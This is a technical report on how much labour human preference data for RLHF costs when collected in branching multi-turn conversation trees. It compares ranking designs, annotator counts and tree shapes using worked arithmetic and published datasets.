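# The cost of ranking replies in branching conversations, and why few comparisons survive at depth

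## What a conversation tree records and what has to be paid for

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained in several stages. One stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses judgments from people who read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A large collection of these judgments is called a preference dataset. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains that developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write a formula for a good reply, and telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Collecting comparisons is still expensive, and Lambert puts a fairly small contract with a data vendor at about $500,000.

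Real conversations go on for more than one exchange, so some collectors ask for preferences throughout. This produces a conversation tree, a set of conversations that share an opening message and split wherever a message has more than one reply.

### Why a comparison needs a shared history

Developers use comparisons in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, which scores replies as people would, and then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. The other way is to train the assistant directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model. *Direct preference optimization* is the best-known method of this kind.

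The usual reward model turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Write $x$ for the conversation so far, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two replies to it, and $r$ for the score. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_1) - r(x,\,y_2))}}$$

With equal scores, each reply has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 raises that to about 88% for the higher-scored reply. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. So these comparisons determine how replies to the same history rank, but not how their scores should compare with those of replies to other histories. Asking people to judge across histories would not easily fix this, because they might favor a reply for following an easier question or a better reply two messages earlier. Both training methods therefore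 need pairs in which everything before the reply is identical.

### One small tree

Suppose a user asks how to get candle wax out of a wool rug. Reply A recommends a warm iron over brown paper, and reply B recommends ice and a blunt knife. After A, the user writes that the paper has stuck, and the assistant offers two answers, A1 and A2. After B, the user writes that a greasy mark remains, and the assistant offers B1 and B2. The tree has nine messages, three from the user and six from the assistant.

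Each message is a *node*. *Sibling replies* are alternative assistant replies to the same user message, with the same conversation before it. A and B are siblings, as are A1 and A2, and B1 and B2. A1 and B1 are both second replies, but they aren't siblings because the conversations before them differ. A *turn* is one user message with the reply or replies to it. Turn 1 is the opening exchange, and this tree has two versions of turn 2. A *path* runs from the opening message to any node and reads as an ordinary conversation. One path consists of the question about wax, reply A, the stuck paper, and A2. Four paths reach the end of the tree.

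A *comparison* is a judgment that one of two sibling replies is better than the other. This tree of nine messages allows three comparisons.

Anyone judging a finished dataset should check that its files preserve these relations. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) stores, for each reply, the turn number (counting from zero), the text, the model, a score from 1 to 100 and a flag for the chosen reply. That is enough when only one reply per turn is continued, because the chosen replies make up the conversation history. When several are continued, each message also needs a pointer to the message it answers, or nobody can work out which replies were siblings.

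### Three ways to grow one, or not

*Full branching* continues every sibling reply, as in the rug example. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) came close to this with volunteers. Its settings called for one new user message after every assistant reply, until the tree reached its maximum size. Automated agents can branch more freely. For *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, they expanded each opening question into at least eight conversations, which the researchers then pruned.

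A *single-path design* compares siblings at each turn and continues only one, usually the preferred one. If A wins in the example, B's half of the tree is never created, leaving six messages and two comparisons. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used this design at the AI company Anthropic, showing workers two replies at every turn and letting them choose which to continue. The number of siblings can change between turns. In PRISM, according to *PRISM-X* (2026), participants rated replies from up to four models at the opening, then two replies per turn from the winning model.

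*Final-turn pair collection* takes an existing conversation and compares two replies to its last user message only. In the example, the wax question, reply A and the follow-up about the stuck paper would already exist, so the collector would pay only for a judgment between A1 and A2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from logs of real chatbot use, had models write new replies for the middle of each conversation, and asked people to judge only the last reply. Lambert describes judging only the final message as normal practice. He says that when collectors ask for a judgment at every turn, the conversation traditionally continues from the chosen answer.

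### The kinds of work

A collector pays for some mixture of five kinds of work, or finds volunteers for it.

A collector can prepare users' opening messages in advance, but follow-ups are harder to prepare because each responds to a reply that has only just been generated. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, annotators were given some of the opening messages but wrote every later user message themselves.

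Kilcher and colleagues' volunteers wrote most replies by hand, often after doing research. Most other collectors use models to generate replies, which in principle requires no human labour. In practice, annotators can have to wait for the replies. Community Alignment's annotators, who were paid by the hour, were warned in their instructions that replies might take a few minutes to appear.

A newcomer has to read a conversation before judging replies in it, while someone who has just held the conversation already knows what it contains. There is still a case for using newcomers. Lambert asks whether the person who wrote a message should also judge the replies, since that person may reward flattery. Having someone else judge them means paying a second person to read the conversation.

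The best measurement of that cost comes from a related task, extracting a user's stated preferences from dialogue. In *Enhancing the Preference Extractor in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), four annotators each labelled 288 items both as full multi-turn dialogues and in a shorter format. The full dialogues took an average of 4.08 hours, or about 51 seconds an item, while the shorter format took 2.92 hours, or about 37 seconds an item. Accuracy was 73% on the full dialogues and 84% on the shorter format. Because the annotators were not comparing replies, these figures are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

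Somebody has to review messages for spam, personal information and careless work. The Community Alignment team put every annotator through ten training tasks, planted attention tests, audited written explanations and removed more than 350 people. The time an annotator spends on one comparison includes none of this work.

**Ranking siblings** means reading each alternative and placing it relative to the others. It is the only one of the five that produces a comparison.

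Collectors often add other tasks to the comparison. For *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, participants at each turn corrected tags describing shifts in mood, answered a set of yes-or-no questions, drafted an ideal reply and compared three variants. Only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six turns, which the paper attributes directly to the burden per turn. Asking for reasons can add a little time or a lot, depending on the method. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), having annotators mark what they liked and disliked in two replies took only 9% longer than a plain choice between them. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), having evaluators talk through their reasoning afterwards took about five times as long as the judgment.

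### Counting usable comparisons

This spending is best measured per *usable comparison*, meaning one that remains after the collector has removed ties, very weak preferences, spam and failed checks. These are the comparisons used in training, and a dataset's advertised total can be much larger.

Counts of messages and trees are a poor guide to the number of comparisons, because a reply can be compared only with other replies to the same message. Of the 66,497 trees that Kilcher and colleagues released, 52,159 consisted of a single opening message. *InterMT* has 52,600 conversations but only 32,459 human preference annotations.

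Label counts can instead overstate the number of pairs compared, since several people may judge the same pair. Wang and colleagues required three to five annotators per pair and kept the three who agreed most. Their labels for 40,476 pairs of replies therefore rest on more than 121,000 judgments. The extra judgments make each label more reliable without adding new pairs.

A choice among several replies can be counted as one comparison or as several. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) offered people up to five options and split each choice into pairs, the winner against each of the others. By that rule, a choice among four yields three comparisons. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) applies the rule to part of the Community Alignment dataset and turns 3,144 choices into 9,432 comparisons. The 233,319 comparisons reported for the full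 dataset seem to count each choice once. Its median annotator completed 26 conversations of two to four turns and made 67 "comparisons", about 2.6 per conversation, which only makes sense if each four-way choice counts as one. Counted in pairs, the same dataset would hold almost 700,000. Both counts are valid, but dividing a budget by one and comparing the result with a dataset that uses the other gives an error of a factor of three. This report counts pairs, although three pairs from one choice share the same winner and so carry less information than three separate judgments.

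The last step is filtering, and collectors differ a good deal in how strictly they do it. Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the worker's preference was stronger than the weakest option available. Wang and colleagues dropped any sample that an annotator had marked as having no valid reply, and any with large disagreements. They released the ties that remained but did not train reward models on them.

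*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports 972 collected judgments, of which 821 remained after the researchers removed incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and odd behaviour. Each remaining judgment therefore cost as much as 1.18 collected ones. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they favoured the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" answers were the unstable ones, so the researchers tested models only on the "much better" answers. In general, if a share $q$ of comparisons survives, a usable comparison costs $1/q$ times as much as a collected one.

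### Three assumed times

Few projects publish how long each piece of work took, so the worked examples all use the same assumed figures, chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Work | Assumed time |
| --- | --- |
| Writing one user message | 60 seconds |
| Reading one reply and placing it among its siblings | 45 seconds |
| Reading one earlier exchange | 30 seconds |
| Obtaining a reply from a model | no human time, unless stated |

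Comparing two replies to a ready-made opening message then takes 90 seconds. A newcomer comparing two replies at turn 3 needs 150 seconds, because they must first read two earlier exchanges. Community Alignment's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, so 90 seconds of their time costs between $0.70 and $2.25.

Measured times for judging one item or pair range from well under 90 seconds to several times that. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* took a median of 47 to 48 seconds per judgment and a mean of 56 to 57, excluding long pauses. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators' median times for rating a pair of 500-word stories on six dimensions ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. In the text-spans experiment, where the replies were long and the questions deliberately difficult, the plain choice took 419 seconds.

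Length probably explains much of this spread. At a reading speed of four words a second, a person can read 180 words in 45 seconds. Wang and colleagues' replies averaged 1,695 characters, or roughly 280 words, which takes 70 seconds to read, not counting the time needed to decide which reply is better. Their earlier turns averaged about 750 characters each, which can be read in about 30 seconds. *PRISM-X* describes instructing models to stay under 50 words, partly to limit participants' fatigue, and 45 seconds is ample for replies that short.

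A planner should therefore time a few dozen real judgments and replace the three times used here with the results. Multiplying all three by the same factor changes the total time but not the order of the designs. Changing one relative to the others can change the order, because long replies add time for every extra sibling and long histories add time for every newcomer at a late turn.

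## Choosing how many replies to rank at each turn

The simplest way to get more comparisons from a turn is to show more replies. Someone has to write the user's message whether two replies follow it or nine, and a newcomer has to read the earlier conversation only once. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of replies, so larger rankings take less work per pair, but each pair provides less information.

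### Counting pairs and judgments

If a node has $K$ sibling replies, a person who ranks them all from best to worst orders all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs. Picking only the best reply orders just the $K-1$ pairs that include it. The collector could also make each pair a separate task, but people would then read each reply $K-1$ times.

A person can also sort the replies with two-way judgments, using earlier answers to decide what to compare next. Four replies have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. Even the best-chosen judgment can't guarantee ruling out more than half of the remaining orders, so 24 become at best 12, then 6, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five judgments. For $K$ replies there are $K!$ possible orders, and no method can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than $\log_2(K!)$ judgments, rounded up.

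The times below use the assumed 45 seconds per reply, with a ready-made opening message and one person doing the ranking.

| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs from a full ranking | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| Pairs from choosing only the best | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Fewest two-way judgments that guarantee a full order | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| Time to read and place every reply | 90 s | 180 s | 405 s |
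| Time per pair, full ranking | 90 s | 30 s | 11 s |
| Time per pair, only the best | 90 s | 60 s | 51 s |
| Total time with every pair as a separate task | 90 s | 540 s | 3,240 s |

With four replies, sorting saves only one judgment out of six. Nearly all of the saving over separate tasks comes from reading each reply once instead of three times. Sorting saves a larger share of judgments on long lists. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), sorting 50 medical images took one annotator 206 judgments and another 211, compared with 1,225 for all pairs. (The formula gives 215, but a sort can finish sooner when the items start in a helpful order.) Each judgment took 2.6 times as long as in the all-pairs version, probably because more of the comparisons in a sort are between items of similar quality. Total time still fell from 25 minutes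 to under 11.

A collector who can tolerate some error doesn't need to compare every pair of replies. According to *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023), randomly chosen pairs can be enough when a rating system like the one used for chess players combines the results. The number of comparisons needed to keep label quality constant then grows roughly as $K \log K$ instead of $K^2$, where $K$ is the number of replies.

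The flat 45 seconds per reply gets less believable as $K$ grows, because the ranker has to place the ninth reply among eight others. Suppose that 70 of the 90 seconds in a two-way comparison are spent reading and 20 deciding. Ranking four replies then takes 140 seconds of reading and five decisions, or 240 seconds. Ranking nine takes 315 seconds of reading and 19 decisions, or 695 seconds. The time per pair still falls as $K$ grows, but less than in the table: it is 40 seconds for four replies and 19 for nine, compared with 30 and 11 at the flat rate.

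### What a ranking is worth

Some pairs in a ranking follow from others. If someone puts A above B and B above C, they have also put A above C without making a new decision. This is why 36 pairs can come from as few as 19 judgments.

A standard model of rankings, the Plackett–Luce model, gives a better idea of their worth. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which a person picks the best reply, then the best of those left, and so on. With $r$ for the score of a reply and $x$ for the conversation so far, the probability of the order $y_1, y_2, \dots, y_K$ is

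$$P(y_1 > y_2 > \dots > y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\,y_j)}}$$

With two replies this reduces to the formula for a single comparison given earlier. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation lets us estimate unknown scores. When all the replies are about equally good, one choice among $m$ of them provides as much Fisher information as $2(m-1)/m$ separate two-way comparisons. A choice among four is therefore equivalent to 1.5 comparisons. A full ranking of four adds a choice among the remaining three (1.33) and a choice between the last two (1), for a total of about 3.8.

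| | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full ranking, worth in separate comparisons | 1 | 3.8 | 12.3 |
| Only the best, worth in separate comparisons | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Time per separate comparison's worth, full ranking | 90 s | 47 s | 33 s |
| Time per separate comparison's worth, only the best | 90 s | 120 s | 228 s |

A full ranking of nine replies is still a good use of time on this measure, though its 36 pairs are worth only about 12 separate comparisons. Choosing only the best reply looks much worse, because a single choice is always worth less than two separate comparisons, however many replies are on the screen. A collector who has four replies to a ready-made message would learn more by asking for comparisons of A with B and C with D than by asking for the best of the four, and both take 180 seconds.

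There is a stronger case for showing more replies when each node takes a fixed amount of time, however many replies are shown. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had people choose the best of four replies to spread out the time spent reading the prompt. If a person first spends 60 seconds writing a follow-up, the equivalent of one comparison takes 150 seconds when choosing between two replies, 146 with three and 160 with four. Even then, there is little to gain from showing more than three, unless the collector wants a wider choice of replies from which to continue the conversation.

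Asking people to rank all the replies is often more efficient than asking only for the best one. If reading a reply takes 35 seconds and each decision takes 20, finding the best of four takes 200 seconds and ranking all four takes 240. The extra 40 seconds increase the answer's value from 1.5 comparisons to 3.8. This assumes that people rank the losing replies as carefully as they pick the winner, which whoever collects the data should check.

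By the same arithmetic, Community Alignment's 233,319 choices among four replies are worth roughly 350,000 separate comparisons, if the replies were of similar quality.

Real rankings are probably worth less than the model implies. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) shows that, in theory, one ranking of $K$ items can replace $K/2$ independent comparisons (rounded down) of the same two options if it includes several copies of each. The paper cautions that this may not hold in practice, because nobody would judge the copies independently. One person's judgments of different replies aren't fully independent either. Someone who dislikes bullet points will mark down every reply that has them, and someone who misreads the question will judge every reply by that misreading. Four separate annotators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake.

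Some experimental evidence suggests that extra pairs from the same item add little. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, annotators marked the passages they disliked, and a model rewrote those passages one at a time, with each rewrite yielding a new pair. This produced pairs more than nine times as fast as plain choices between two replies. The researchers trained one model on all 1,303 rewrite pairs and another on a sample of 277. In contests judged by people, the models earned ratings of 1,634 and 1,620, a difference well within the noise. A model trained on 277 plain choices scored only 1,465, so the kind of pair seems to have mattered far more than the number. These were rewrites rather than rankings, but the researchers' warning against simply counting pairs applies to both.

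### Neighbours in a long ranking

Adding replies also narrows the gap in quality between neighbours in the ranking. Suppose the replies' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two random replies then differ by 1.13 on average, and at that gap a person prefers the better one about 76% of the time. Neighbours in a ranking of four differ by 0.69 on average, which lowers the rate to 67%. In a ranking of nine, the average gap is 0.37 and the rate is 59%, close to chance. The best and worst of the nine differ by almost 3, and people would order them correctly about 95% of the time.

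A long ranking therefore mixes very reliable pairs with very doubtful ones, and the order alone doesn't show which are which. One crude remedy is to discard neighbouring pairs, which leaves 28 of the 36 pairs from nine replies but only 3 of the 6 from four. The time per remaining pair is 14 seconds for nine replies and 60 seconds for four. Asking how strong each preference is would work better, since neighbours can differ greatly in quality, but it adds to the work.

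### How InstructGPT's developers used rankings

The best-known case of long rankings comes from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Its developers gave labelers between four and nine replies to rank for each prompt, to speed up the collection of comparisons (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). They had about 33,000 training prompts for the reward model, which would imply roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before they removed ties.

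At first they shuffled all the pairs together, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning it fitted the examples it had seen and did worse on new ones. This happened because each reply appears in several pairs. With nine replies, each appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on the same text eight times.

The developers' solution was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together and average their losses:

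$$\text{loss for one prompt} = -\frac{1}{K(K-1)/2} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log P(\text{preferred reply beats the other})$$

The model now scored each reply once and learned from the whole ranking in a single update. Overfitting stopped, accuracy on held-out comparisons improved, and training took less computation. Lambert points out that the averaging also keeps a prompt with nine replies from having six times the influence of a prompt with four, since nine replies generate 36 pairs and four generate only six.

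A finished dataset should record which pairs came from the same ranking. Without that record, nobody can group the pairs for training or correct for their dependence when estimating how much the data can show.

### Learning from the whole order

Splitting a ranking into pairs is convenient, but it treats overlapping judgments as though they were separate. Another approach is to fit the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two mathematically. Both recover the true scores given enough data, which helps to explain why InstructGPT's method worked. With large samples, though, fitting whole rankings gives more precise estimates from the same labels.

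In simulations with four and nine replies and between 10 and 500 rankings, fitting whole rankings gave smaller errors than splitting them, and the advantage was larger with nine replies. So the more replies people rank, the more accuracy a developer stands to lose by splitting the rankings.

The error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove for split pairs also shows why the number of pairs is a poor measure of sample size. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of rankings, and that part of the formula doesn't include the number of pairs in each ranking. Doubling the number of prompts tightens the bound by about 30%, while lengthening each ranking has no such direct effect. Longer rankings can still help by covering more kinds of difference between replies. The bound is only a ceiling on the error, so it doesn't determine how much they help in practice.

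The theory makes two strong assumptions: that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, whereas developers usually train the whole network, and that people rank by repeatedly choosing the best remaining reply. If labelers instead pick out the best and worst replies and place the rest arbitrarily in between, the whole-ranking method would treat that arbitrary order as a real preference. Developers who have kept the complete rankings can test both methods on held-out judgments. If they have kept only the winners, they can still fit each choice directly, without splitting it into pairs, as Ziegler and colleagues did with choices among four replies.

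### Time and agreement as the list grows

The ideal experiment would give similar people the same conversations with two, four or nine replies to rank at each turn, and record how long the ranking took and how consistent it was. The evidence here is less direct and comes from studies that differ in much more than the number of options.

Most of the time spent ranking replies goes to reading. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not statistically significantly faster at comparing two captions than at rating one, and each task took around 10 seconds. Comparing may well have been the easier decision, but it required about twice as much reading. Chat replies are far longer than captions, so $K$ replies should take at least $K$ times as long to read as one. Each pair in the text-spans experiment took 419 seconds. At half that time per reply,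 ranking nine long, difficult answers could take more than half an hour.

Ties further increase the time needed to collect each preference. Judgments in *PERSONAJUDGE* took a little under a minute each, but in 43.9% of those about harmlessness and 31.1% of those about helpfulness, the annotators answered that neither reply was better. Dividing the average times by the share of judgments that expressed a preference gives about 100 seconds per preference for harmlessness and 83 for helpfulness. Some annotators called ties much more often than others, and among the ten who did both tasks, those who called more ties in one mostly called more in the other. A pilot with only two or three annotators could therefore give a misleading estimate of the tie rate.

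Agreement is harder to compare, because guessing succeeds half the time with two options and only a quarter of the time with four. One rough correction is to subtract the agreement expected from guessing from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest possible improvement over guessing. A result of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

| Who agreed with whom | Options | Agreement | Guessing | Corrected |
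| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| InstructGPT's training labelers, with one another | 2 (assumed) | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Raters in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* | 3 | 67% | 33% | 0.51 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with one another | 4 | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with hired labelers on summaries | 4 | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, with hired labelers on sentiment | 4 | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |

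The top three rows are very similar, and the text-spans experiment reported 0.47 on a comparable scale for choices between two replies. These results don't suggest that picking a favourite becomes much less reliable when the options increase from two to four, but the match could easily be a coincidence, since the tasks and the people were different. The bottom two rows show how much the people matter. With four options, corrected agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.47 depending on who was judging and what. Better instructions and training might therefore improve reliability more than showing fewer replies would.

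None of these figures covers the middle places of a long ranking, where mistakes seem most likely. Zhu and colleagues cite advice to ask people about no more than seven options, and InstructGPT's longest rankings exceeded that limit. Four or five replies is a safer starting point for a collector who hasn't tested longer lists, particularly when the same person must rank again at the next turn.

### Replies worth comparing

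More replies help only if they differ in ways people care about. Suppose two of four replies are nearly identical. Of the six pairs, one is a tie and two repeat other pairs, which leaves three distinct comparisons. The time per distinct comparison therefore doubles from 30 seconds to 60.

Exact duplicates are easy to remove, but replies with different wording can still share the same outlook. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* studied this using two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security and survival to one on self-expression. The paper sampled four replies at a time from each of 21 language models. In 60% to 80% of cases, a set contained no reply on the traditional side, or none on the survival side. People who wanted such a reply could not show it through their choice.

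The team asked one model to write all four replies together and make them represent diverse values, instead of sampling each reply independently. The average share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%.

The team then tested whether this variety improved training. They took opening messages from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidate replies. A language model, standing in for people, chose the reply closest to a given value. Each message contributed three pairs. In one test, they used direct preference optimization to push a small Llama model towards traditional values and compared it with the original. The model trained on independent samples from one model won 49% of the comparisons, no better than chance. Training on PRISM's own replies, which came from 21 models, raised this to 56%, and training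 on the deliberately varied replies raised it to 81%. All three sets used the same amount of labelling, so the whole gain came from having better replies to compare.

Community Alignment used this method for the human choices too. At the opening turn, annotators saw three varied replies and one ordinary reply, and at later turns all four were varied. The experiment shows that similar replies limit what a model can learn about values. It doesn't measure how many comparisons are wasted on near-duplicates in everyday tasks such as coding or planning a trip, where the differences that matter may have little to do with values. A pilot can measure this directly by counting how often annotators call two replies equal.

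Picking a single winner also hides cases in which several replies are good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts, each judged by three people, and found that 79.4% had more than one reply that at least two of the three considered acceptable, while 19.6% had exactly one. When several replies are acceptable, splitting the choice into pairs would usually label one of them as rejected. The counting method could also change which option came out ahead. One led when the researchers counted only the winners, and another led when they counted every reply with majority support. Letting people mark ties, or mark all the replies they would accept, keeps this information for little extra effort.

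### Paying for more than one ranker

Because individual judgments are noisy, many collectors ask several people to rank the same replies. This multiplies the time spent reading and ranking without adding any pairs. Three people ranking four replies take 540 seconds in total, or 90 seconds for each of the six pairs. One person would take the same 90 seconds to judge a single pair, so the repeated rankings cancel all the time that showing four replies appears to save.

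The collector then has to merge the rankings. *OpenAssistant Conversations* uses a voting method called ranked pairs, which first counts, for each pair of replies, how many people preferred each one. In the paper's example, two people rank A above B above C, and one ranks B above A above C. A beats B by two votes to one, while A and B each beat C by three to none. The method accepts results in order from most to least lopsided, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Nothing is skipped in this example, so the merged order is A, B, C. A contradiction arises when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

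InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair is equally hard and people err independently, that rate implies that one person matches the majority view of a large group about 84% of the time, and the majority of three people matches it about 93% of the time. By this rough estimate, tripling the labour cuts the share of wrong labels from about 16% to 7%. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and the gain will be smaller where opinion is closely divided. If people are split evenly over two replies, extra rankers can only confirm that there is no clear winner.

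Adding rankers can also reduce ties. In *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022), which merged people's assessments of one another's projects, the final rankings had fewer ties as the number of voters grew, with every merging method tested. Fewer ties mean that more pairs of replies have a winner, but a reply that wins by two votes to one may not win with three different rankers. Keeping the individual votes lets a developer distinguish these narrow wins from unanimous ones.

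Additional rankers take even more time later in a conversation, because each newcomer also has to read the earlier exchanges. At turn 3, this raises the time to rank four replies from 180 seconds to 240, so three newcomers need 12 minutes in total for one node. Each further turn adds another 30 seconds per newcomer.

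## Adding up the work in a whole tree

Ranking the replies to one user message usually takes a few minutes. The time needed for a whole tree depends on how many user messages it contains. That number can grow very fast, because every reply the collector continues adds a new user message and another set of replies to rank.

### Full trees and single paths

Suppose every user message gets $b$ sibling replies, every continued reply gets one follow-up from the user, and conversations last $T$ turns. Turn 1 has one user message and $b$ replies. Under full branching each of those replies gets a follow-up, so turn 2 has $b$ user messages and $b \times b = b^2$ replies. Every later turn again has $b$ times as many replies as the one before, for a total of

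$$b + b^2 + \dots + b^T = \frac{b(b^T - 1)}{b - 1}$$

The short form comes from multiplying the sum by $b$ and subtracting the original sum, which cancels everything except the first and last terms. Each user message needs one ranking, so the number of rankings is this total divided by $b$.

In a single-path design, only one reply per turn gets a follow-up, so each turn adds $b$ replies and one ranking, for a total of $bT$ replies and $T$ rankings over $T$ turns. With three replies per user message and four turns, the two designs compare as follows.

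| | User messages, full branching | Replies, full branching | User messages, single path | Replies, single path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turn 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Turn 2 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Turn 3 | 9 | 27 | 1 | 3 |
| Turn 4 | 27 | 81 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 4 | 12 |

A fifth turn would bring the full tree to 363 replies and the single path to 15.

Three replies form three pairs, so in this example the number of pairs equals the number of replies. At the assumed times, with a ready-made opening message, the full tree takes 39 minutes of writing follow-ups and 90 minutes of ranking, while the single path takes 3 minutes of writing and 9 minutes of ranking. At Community Alignment's pay rates, the full tree costs about $60 to $194 and the single path about $6 to $18. But the full tree yields ten times as many pairs, so the time per pair is almost the same, at 65 seconds for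 the full tree and 60 for the single path.

The bigger difference is in where the pairs come from. One full tree takes 129 minutes, which is enough time for nearly 11 single-path trees. Those would give slightly more pairs in total, but only about 32 at turn 4, compared with 81 from the full tree. All 81, however, would go back to the same opening message, so the full tree would not give a collector late comparisons on many subjects. Most would also come from conversations that already included a weaker reply, since only one of the 27 user messages at turn 4 follows three winning replies in a row. The others are useful for teaching an assistant to recover from a weaker answer, but are less typical of what a good assistant will face.

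The estimate of 65 seconds per pair is also optimistic, because it assumes that nobody has to reread anything. One person can follow a single conversation for four turns, but not 27 versions of it. If a new person writes each user message and ranks the replies to it, the full tree needs another 51 minutes of reading, and the time per pair rises to 90 seconds.

Collectors can also continue some of the replies at each turn, rather than one or all of them. If they continue $c$ of the $b$ replies to each user message, turn $t$ has $b \times c^{\,t-1}$ replies. Continuing two of three replies for four turns gives 45 replies and 15 rankings. Over many turns, the total grows much faster with $c$, the number of replies continued, than with $b$, the number shown. With four replies per user message instead of three, a single path of four turns grows from 12 replies to 16, while a full tree, where $c$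 also rises from three to four, grows from 120 to 340.

Few projects can collect 120 replies for every opening message, let alone 340. A collector who wants branching therefore usually needs to limit the size of each tree, and that limit determines how many late comparisons there will be.

### How OpenAssistant's volunteers built trees

OpenAssistant, the volunteer project behind *OpenAssistant Conversations*, is a good case to work through because Kilcher and colleagues published its settings.

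The project's website gave each volunteer one task at a time, which might be to write an opening message, a reply as the assistant, or a follow-up as the user, to review someone else's message, or to rank the replies to one message. Volunteers could choose a kind of task or take a random one, which the software picked according to what the trees needed most. Dozens of people could therefore contribute to a single tree without talking to each other.

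The main advantage was that little work was wasted when a volunteer left. If one person is responsible for a four-turn conversation and quits after turn 2, the collector loses half of it. On OpenAssistant, somebody else could write the next message.

The tasks differed a lot in effort and popularity. Writing an opening message was so popular that the project held a lottery to decide which messages would grow into trees, and its published settings allowed only 100 trees to be active at once. Writing as the assistant took the most effort, so it earned more points on the site's leaderboards, including some that came later if other volunteers ranked the reply highly. Follow-ups had looser standards and could ask for clarification, change the request or take the conversation in a new direction.

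Reviewers read a message and the conversation before it, then marked whether it was spam, whether it broke the guidelines and how good it was. The settings required the full set of labels for all opening messages and assistant replies, but for only 10% of follow-ups.

These settings matter most for the count:

| Setting | Published value |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum depth of a tree | 5 |
| Maximum replies to one message | 2 |
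| Follow-ups to each assistant reply | 1 |
| Target size of a tree | 9 messages |
| Reviews of each message | 3 |
| Rankings that each reply must take part in | 3 |

### Two ways to spend nine messages

Nine messages can make trees of different shapes. If the volunteers finish each level before starting the next, they write one opening message, two replies, two follow-ups and four replies to those follow-ups. That fills the tree in two turns. If they instead follow up only one reply at each turn, the nine messages cover three turns.

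| | Level by level | Along one path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening message | 1 | 1 |
| Replies at turn 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Follow-ups opening turn 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Replies at turn 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Follow-ups opening turn 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Replies at turn 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Sibling pairs at turns 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both trees contain three pairs, the most that nine messages can form under these settings. Each pair takes three messages, since it needs a user message and two replies.

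Some arrangements contain fewer pairs. Suppose both first replies get a follow-up, each follow-up gets a single reply, and both of those replies get a follow-up. The tree then has nine messages but only one pair, at turn 1. A setting in the OpenAssistant software made such trees less likely by favouring messages with fewer than two replies when it handed out reply tasks. This encouraged volunteers to finish a pair before moving on.

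OpenAssistant's trees grew more like full branching than a single path, but the software selected tasks partly at random, so real trees could fall between the two shapes in the table.

A tree of $S$ messages can hold at most $S/(b+1)$ user messages that each have all $b$ replies. On a single path, this is also the maximum number of turns. With two replies per user message, each turn on a single path adds three messages, while under full branching each turn adds twice as many messages as the one before. One full turn then takes 3 messages, two take 9, three take 21 and four take 45. A target of 45 messages would allow four turns under full branching and 15 along a single path.

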